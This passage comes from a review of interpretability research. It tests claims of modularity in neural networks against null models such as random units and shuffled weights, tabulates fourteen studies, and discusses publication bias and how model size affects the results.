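Module names need their own baseline. Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise the texts that most activated each module, which produced names such as "Algorithmic Programming". Even for random directions in BERT, the sentences with the highest activations had recognisable patterns, so the researchers could test the module names by also summarising the top texts for random groups of neurons.

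They also report that broad modules split into narrower ones as the number of modules rises. For example, a module for writing in general splits into modules for creative, formal and professional writing. The permutation test that Rossigneux and Haroun used for their classes would be a suitable test of this claim. The study did not include ablations, so it cannot show that the model's writing depends on the writing modules.

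### The rule applied to fourteen studies

| Study | Claim tested | Null model and result | Share left | Relevant null model not run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Models depend on their language units | Random units: effect size 0.8 vs 0.1 | 88% | Random units of similar activity | Survived |
| Saha and colleagues | Recurrent networks have separate subspaces for motion and colour | Refits to shuffled targets: 0.261 vs 0.010 | 96% | An untrained model, for their language results | Survived |
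| *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* | T5 has functional experts | Random groups: 12.0% vs 0.7% for tasks, 33.8% vs 25.2% for word senses | 94% and 25% | Noise added to random experts | Survived for tasks, shrank for word senses |
| Rossigneux and Haroun | Classes depend on their own modules | Blocks in an ordinary network: gap of 18.2 vs 6.8 in the third layer, 11.0 vs 10.6 in the second | 63% and 4% | Random groups matched for activity | Survived in the third layer, no clear difference in the second |
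| Filan and colleagues | Training makes weights more clustered | Shuffled weights: n-cut 8.88 vs 9.18 | 21% | Shuffles that keep each neuron's total strength | Shrank |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Training makes related topics share neurons | One random network: similar overall pattern | No single figure | Several random networks | Shrank |
| Heap and colleagues | Latents that are easy to explain reflect learning | Random transformers: overlapping scores | None clear | Several random copies of the larger models | Failed |
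| Jamaa and colleagues | Localizers find the units needed for mathematics and theory of mind | Random units: no significant difference | None clear | Random units of similar activity | Failed |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Communities of weight matrices serve particular skills | Random sets of matrices: no clear advantage | None clear | Skills shuffled among data sets | Failed |
| Golechha and colleagues | Clustered weights produce more specialised groups | Groups in ordinary networks: also specialised | None clear | Untrained networks | Failed |
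| Li, Michaud and colleagues | Latents form separate lobes | None for this claim | – | Smoothly varying data | Never tested |
| Shi and colleagues | Subnetworks are selective for one calculation | None, only networks with other penalties or none | – | Random masks and shuffled importance scores | Never tested |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons form decoupled modules | None, only other clustering algorithms | – | Smoothly varying data and an untrained model | Never tested |
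| *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* | Texts of one kind have similar activations | None | – | Labels shuffled among texts | Never tested |

The table over-represents studies that illustrate a particular null model, so its counts do not estimate how often modularity claims survive.

The claims that survived mostly concern very different functions, such as processing language or judging motion instead of colour. None concerns a subject such as law or biology. The 88% share for language units might also be lower with a control matched for activity.

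In the studies where the effect shrank, the null model explained most, but not all, of the pattern. A small effect can still be real, but it makes the claim less useful in practice, because an engineer who wants to edit one module needs it to be largely separate from the rest of the network.

When a modularity claim fails, the network may still have modules that the method missed. Untested claims might also be true, and some, such as the one about the OPT models, would be easy to test.

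### Publication bias and the choice of models

Publication bias could make published claims look more reliable than they are. Suppose researchers test 100 modularity claims, of which 20 are true, against a good null model. 16 of the true claims pass, along with 4 (5%) of the 80 false ones. If researchers publish only the claims that pass, readers see 20 successes, 16 of them true, and none of the 80 failures.

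If a weak null model lets through half of the false claims, 40 false claims pass along with the 16 true ones. Readers again see only successes, but now 71% of them are false. Publication bias therefore does the most harm where null models are weak.

Nobody seems to have measured this bias for modularity claims. Four of the fourteen studies report failures, so negative results do get published. But some of those papers also had a positive finding, such as the smaller circuits of Golechha and colleagues, and a paper that reports only a failed search for modules may be harder to publish. Researchers can also choose among many statistics, layers and numbers of groups before they publish. Registering the claim and the null model in advance would limit both problems.

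The tests also provide little evidence about the largest current models. Many tests used image classifiers, small recurrent networks, or language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, partly because outside researchers usually cannot record activations in proprietary models. Compute is also a constraint, especially for methods that train a new autoencoder for every random network.

Model size can change the outcome of a test. For example, a researcher who tested only the smallest Pythia model would have had more confidence in the explanation score that Heap and colleagues examined.

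Older models may also lack modules that newer ones have. GPT-2 fails the reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues used, so it is unlikely to have modules for them. But larger models do not always give positive results. Jamaa and colleagues found no advantage for localizers in models with up to 90 billion parameters.
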